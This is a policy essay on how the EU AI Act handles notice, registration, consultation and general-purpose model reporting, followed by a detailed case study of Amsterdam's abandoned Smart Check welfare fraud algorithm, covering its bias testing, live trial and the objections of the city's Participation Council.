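The reasons given for it were practical. Companies were supposed to have technical standards showing them how to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author keeps up to date, reports that they had published only one by October 2026, on quality management. Many governments were late too. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points, three of them provisionally.

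These are good reasons to postpone the duties on testing and documentation, but weaker reasons to postpone notice. An employer can tell applicants that software will rank them without waiting for a European standard. It does need to know whether its software counts as high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on this were still a draft in the summer of 2026. But few employers could have doubted that a program for filtering job applications was on the list of high-risk uses. The EU could have kept the original date for the notice duty in Article 26(11) for the obvious cases.

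The delay will last longer for some people. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, a single unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. If a vendor releases a hiring tool in November 2027, employers could keep buying it for years without having to give applicants the new notice. Developers revise software often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption, but an applicant can't tell when that happens. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

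### A database without the reasons

Article 49 requires developers to register their Annex III systems in an EU database, and Article 71 makes most of the database public and easy to search. Public bodies must also register their use of a system, with a summary of their rights impact assessment, but private deployers don't have to. A job applicant could look up Eightfold's software but couldn't find a list of the employers that use it. Frontier system cards also don't list the organizations that deploy the model.

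According to the Act's text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU database that the public can't see. A traveller misidentified by border software would therefore learn less from this database than from Canada's register, which at least names the program.

Developers can also exempt a system with an Annex III use from the high-risk tier themselves if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that profiles people can't be exempted. The Commission wanted to stop registering exempted systems, but Parliament and the national governments refused, according to the law firm Cooley. They instead shortened the registration entry, which no longer includes the developer's summary of why the system is not high-risk or the countries where it is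 on sale.

That summary was the part of the entry most useful to critics. National authorities can still demand the developer's full assessment, and the entry still names the legal exemption. But a trade union that doubts an exemption now has no published reasoning to dispute, whereas anyone can read the answers a Canadian department gave when it rated its own system. The amendment probably saves developers very little work, because they still have to write the assessment.

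Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can see more than the public can. Under the amended Article 77, they now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the company if necessary. This could help a small equality body that a company would otherwise ignore, provided its country has a working authority.

### How consultation was lost

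The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no individual rights or remedies for people affected by AI, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version that added several. Parliament also wanted deployers to hear from affected people before putting a system into use. It lost most of these additions in negotiations with the national governments.

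| | Parliament's version, 2023 | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the effect on rights | Deployers of nearly all high-risk systems | Public bodies, companies providing public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
| Affected groups | Deployers involve their representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies; small companies exempt | Deployers list the groups |
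| A serious risk with no plan to reduce it | Deployer must not use the system | No such rule in the assessment |
| AI at work | Employers consult workers' representatives, aiming for agreement | Employers inform them |

Under the final text, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer makes an assessment describing how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the national authority. An ordinary employer doesn't have to make this assessment, and neither does a company like PayPal when it hires, although it might have to for its lending.

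The final Act mentions consultation only in a recital, which suggests that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, especially in the public sector. A welfare office can therefore assess a fraud detector without speaking to any claimants and still comply with Article 27. The same recital, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, recommends complaint procedures as a way to limit harm.

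The 2026 amendments may unintentionally bring back a little consultation. They let deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same material. When organisations make that assessment, European data protection law requires them to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". Organisations can easily decide that it isn't appropriate, so this will help mainly where a deployer already wanted to consult people.

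Parliament's version would have made every system wait six weeks, delaying harmless tools along with dangerous ones, and equality bodies with a few dozen staff would have received far more drafts than they could read. Many groups, including job applicants, have no obvious representatives. These are reasons to ask fewer people about fewer systems, and the negotiators could have kept the duty for the systems with the gravest effects.

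The Act lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers more strongly than it does, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. In Germany, for example, employers must discuss planned uses of AI with the works council in good time, and the council has a say over guidelines for selecting staff even when AI draws them up. Applicants aren't represented on the council, but its members know the jobs and can question what the software selects for.

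### Two ways to grade consultation

The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, published model rules in 2022 for public bodies that make decisions with algorithms. Under the rules, some systems always need an impact assessment and others never do. A questionnaire determines whether the rest need one. When an assessment is needed, the public body writes it and publishes a report. If the system is high-risk, independent experts also review the assessment and the public can comment. This gives people a say where mistakes would be serious, without requiring public consultation on routine systems such as those that process parking permits.

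The other proposal uses a score. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, drafted it for a committee of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. A project team rates how grave a possible harm would be, how many people it could reach and how likely it is, then adds the three ratings to get a "risk index number". The total falls into one of four bands, from low to very high. The higher the band, the more thoroughly the team should involve affected people. Involvement can range from informing them to giving them a share in the decision.

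Adding the ratings makes the scale easy to use but can mislead. A serious but unlikely harm to a few people may get the same total as a mild, likely harm to many. The first group may need long conversations with the team, while a survey might be enough for the second. As in Canada, the score also depends on a team's view of its own project.

The model rules are the better basis for a legal duty, because a fixed list is harder to manipulate than a score. The Turing framework is more useful once the duty applies, since it helps a team choose between a survey, a panel and a shared decision. Neither is binding. In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted a related method, known as HUDERIA, which still involves affected people but is voluntary. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models, still has to produce a questionnaire for Article 27.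 The office could include questions about which affected groups the deployer consulted and what changed as a result. Some deployers might then consult people to avoid the embarrassment of leaving those answers blank.

### What model developers send to the AI Office

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documents for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

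In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that turns these duties into routine documentation. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a Model Report when they release such a model. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluation, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, much as a safety case does. Signatories must examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code suggests community consultations as one way to do this but doesn't require them.

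The public gets at most a summary, which signatories agree to publish only "if and insofar as" it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove from it commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California's law gives the public a firmer right, since it requires a transparency report with every new frontier model. The main advantage of the European arrangement is that the confidential version goes to an authority that, unlike METR, has real power.

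Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not approve models in advance, and a Model Report that arrives on release day comes too late to prevent an early mistake.

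The 2026 law also put the AI Office in charge of many finished systems where one company makes both the model and the product. The Office must publish its decisions on these systems, including the company's name, the main findings and any penalty. It can open a case after a complaint from an ordinary person. The rules on models themselves give companies that build on a model a formal right to complain. People affected by the model can write to the AI Office, but they have no such right.

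### One model, many tiers

The Act's tiers work well for a product with one purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk wherever it is sold, which triggers a duty to tell applicants. A general-purpose model doesn't fit into a single tier, because someone might use the same chatbot to draft a birthday poem, which is unregulated, and then to compare twenty job applicants' CVs.

The Act assigns duties according to how a system is used. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can take on the legal duties of a developer, including testing and documentation. This puts responsibility on the party that chose the risky use. But a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know that she may now legally count as the developer of a high-risk AI system, and she couldn't test the model properly even if she did.

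From December 2027 the original developer must help by supplying documents, information about known failures and access for testing. The amending law spelled out this list but kept an exception. A developer doesn't have to hand over anything if it has clearly stated that its system must not become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough. The applicant would then depend on an employer that had broken those terms and a developer that owed the employer no help.

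Grading models by computing power identifies those that might help someone build a weapon, a danger everyone shares, and the evidence goes to specialists. It can't show which individuals need a notice, because a small model can reject an applicant as unfairly as a large one. The EU therefore needs to grade AI by use as well as by computing power, but its list of uses also has gaps. For instance, software that helps a private landlord choose tenants isn't clearly on the list unless it judges their creditworthiness. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission reviewed the list, Annex III, in May 2026 and decided that it needed no immediate changes.

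The AI Office could use the reports it already receives to connect the two scales. Developers can often estimate from their business contracts and traffic what share of a model's use involves hiring, credit or public benefits. If each Model Report included these shares and the AI Office published them, national authorities would know which employers' associations, banks and welfare offices to question first about people who never received a notice.

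## Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm and the people it would have scored

In 2021 Amsterdam consulted representatives of welfare recipients while it was developing a fraud detector called Smart Check. The EU AI Act suggests such consultation but does not require it. The city also tested the system for bias, asked outsiders to review it, published a description and ran a trial before deciding whether to adopt it. It abandoned the project in November 2023. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025.

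Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of a magazine article, explains why the city was so careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

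### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. The investigation may also delay her payments. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first check. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning roughly that it was likely to contain a serious error, deliberate or not. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for investigation. The designers left out nationality and gender, and chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score. The model could not refuse anyone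 a benefit, because staff still investigated and made the decision.

The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people could avoid debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

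The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the prejudices of the staff who chose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also points out that more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such cases is likely to suspect too many applicants.

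### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare and work on behalf of the people who depended on them. Its founding rules, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), allowed up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for people on benefits or in sheltered work, and the rest were for organisations representing them. The city had to inform the council in good time and expressly consider its advice, but could reject the advice.

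Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. By the end of that year, the team had explained the model's purpose, the data and variables it used, a bias analysis and the effect on caseworkers' jobs, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled wanting to know whether the system would be "to my advantage or disadvantage". The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop.

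| Objection | What it concerned | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Variables such as year of birth discriminate | How the model worked | Removed age and other variables |
| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | Whether to have the model | Took more care to show that it used the data responsibly |
| The city uses algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control | Who decides | Published a description and informed the elected city council, both in spring 2023 |

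The city's engineers could address the first objection, but not the second, by changing the model's variables. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify such an intrusion. The city could fairly reply that caseworkers already checked every application and that the model was meant to reduce the number of investigations. But in March 2022, members were being asked to accept the intrusion before anyone had shown that benefit.

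Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system. He may be right about the council, but its members had just watched an algorithm help ruin thousands of families, and their fear of discrimination turned out to be reasonable.

The city tested the model on recent applications in May 2022, two months after the council gave its advice, so members advised the city without seeing the strongest evidence for their first objection. They had stopped taking part in the project by the time of the test, which probably made it easier for the city to treat the results as a technical problem.

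### Finding and correcting the bias

For the May 2022 test, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

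Whether a model counts as biased depends partly on how the tester measures its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
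| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged about 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. By the fourth measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. When two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city's choice was sensible, but it was a choice about who should bear the harm of mistakes, and welfare recipients had as much reason to take part in it as the data scientists did.

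To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western. The team did the opposite for cases that had not needed investigation. This weakened the link the model could learn between facts common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation.

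After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often in the city's tests, which also suggested it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But it was still biased against men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women.

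Other reviewers were satisfied. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

### The live trial

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It dates the trial from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Some of the biases reversed:

| More likely to be wrong about | Caseworkers | First model | After correction | Live trial |
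|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Nearly equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | No figure | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | Parents |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem than before. The cut-off score was probably too low, which would be easy to fix, but the new biases were harder to explain.

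The trial was small enough that chance may account for some of the differences between groups. For example, if the city scored 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. That gap of 18 people could plausibly be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many men and women, with the same percentage difference between them, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

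The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the figures behind its version, so outsiders can check it more easily. The city ran the calculations for those figures itself because privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records. It could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

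The trial could have settled the disagreement if caseworkers had screened the same applications without seeing the scores, because the city could then have compared their mistakes with the model's. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human review of the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible.

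The people in the trial may not have known about it. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists the data the model used, the staff who checked its results and a contact address, but describes no notice to applicants. Like Canada's register of AI systems, it helps mainly people who already know to look. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still presents the model as fairer and more effective than staff, and it gives no results from the trial.

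### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the trial. He could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a system with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. De Koning and others on the project had wanted about another year to improve the model. The council supported the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000, including Deloitte's fee.

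The city stopped using Smart Check mainly because of the trial. The Participation Council had told it to stop 20 months earlier, but the city corrected the model and used it on real people. De Koning said of the moment after the correction, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the trial had gone well, the city would very likely have kept using Smart Check despite the council's objection.

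Consultation still had some effect. It removed age from the model, and it probably made a biased result harder to defend, because recipients had warned of bias. In early November, a few weeks before the announcement, De Zwart also advised the city to stop. He thought the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify the risk. The alderman's stated reason matches De Zwart's concern about unequal treatment. The alderman did not adopt the Participation Council's view that the city should not score applicants at all.

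### Back to the caseworkers

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that ending the project was "a bit like no decision". The caseworkers' bias did not surprise Van der Vliet, who said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

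The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from Groot Wassink, lists the protections in place in 2024. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take training on dealing with differences between people. The second check may catch a wrong refusal, but it comes too late to spare an applicant a needless investigation.

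The letter also announces a trial that would add random checks to the usual ones. This is a good idea, because investigators who check only the people caseworkers already suspect can't learn how many errors there are among everyone else. Random checks would show whether caseworkers suspect women more often than their applications justify. They would also have given Smart Check better training data.

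The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, soon after the project ended, because an evaluation had found that the consultation system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam (2024)). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two were connected. For about a year the city consulted client organisations without a formal council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a replacement with more practical support but no more power, since the city must consider its advice but may reject it. Members of the old council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those who know most about Smart Check.

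### A system stopped and an objection overruled

There is a strong case for calling this a success. Amsterdam looked for bias, found it and gave up a project its staff had worked on for years. It shared its code with journalists almost immediately, while other governments had made Lighthouse Reports fight more than a year for theirs. A city that skipped the live trial would have adopted the corrected model because of its good laboratory results, and welfare applicants would have suffered from its mistakes.

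But that success addressed only the objection about how the model worked. Recipients also objected to the city using their personal data this way even if the model was accurate, and their advice on that point changed nothing. Elected politicians had little more influence. They heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the trial, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

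The city could have taken the advice of March 2022 to the elected council and asked for a vote on whether to continue. That would have delayed the project by a few weeks and given the objection a chance of winning. At California's hearings on driverless cars, San Francisco at least got its answer before the vote. A veto for the Participation Council would have gone too far, because fifteen people can't fully represent about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might prefer a fair model to a biased caseworker, and because other residents pay for the system too.

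The city now uses the case to teach its staff about consultation. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the design and use of Smart Check. It mentions that the city eventually dropped the algorithm, but not that the council's main advice was to stop. A civil servant who read only the guidelines could conclude that consultation is a way to improve a system the city has already chosen.

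Another example in the guidelines is a route planner that people with mobility impairments are helping to design. Consultation is easier there because the participants want the product to exist. The city and the welfare recipients disagreed from the start about whether Smart Check should exist.

### How typical the objection is

Research in two other countries suggests that Amsterdam's recipients were not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises a study in *Nature Communications* that surveyed more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example eight weeks, for a human official to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients were markedly less willing than other participants to choose the AI.

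Many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was equally fast and accurate. This resembles the Participation Council's second objection, which better accuracy would not remove. Telling participants they could appeal to a human official raised their trust only slightly. An appeal is still worth having for someone wrongly refused, but it is a poor substitute for asking people beforehand whether they want the system.

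The study also found that people who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who rely on their own sense of what recipients will accept may well make the same mistake. But the choices were hypothetical, and nobody in the study was consulted about a real system. The study therefore shows that the objection is common, but not how often it changes or stops a government's plans.

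Welfare recipients in Amsterdam also had other priorities. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a system would also raise privacy questions, but the Participation Council might have been glad to help design it.
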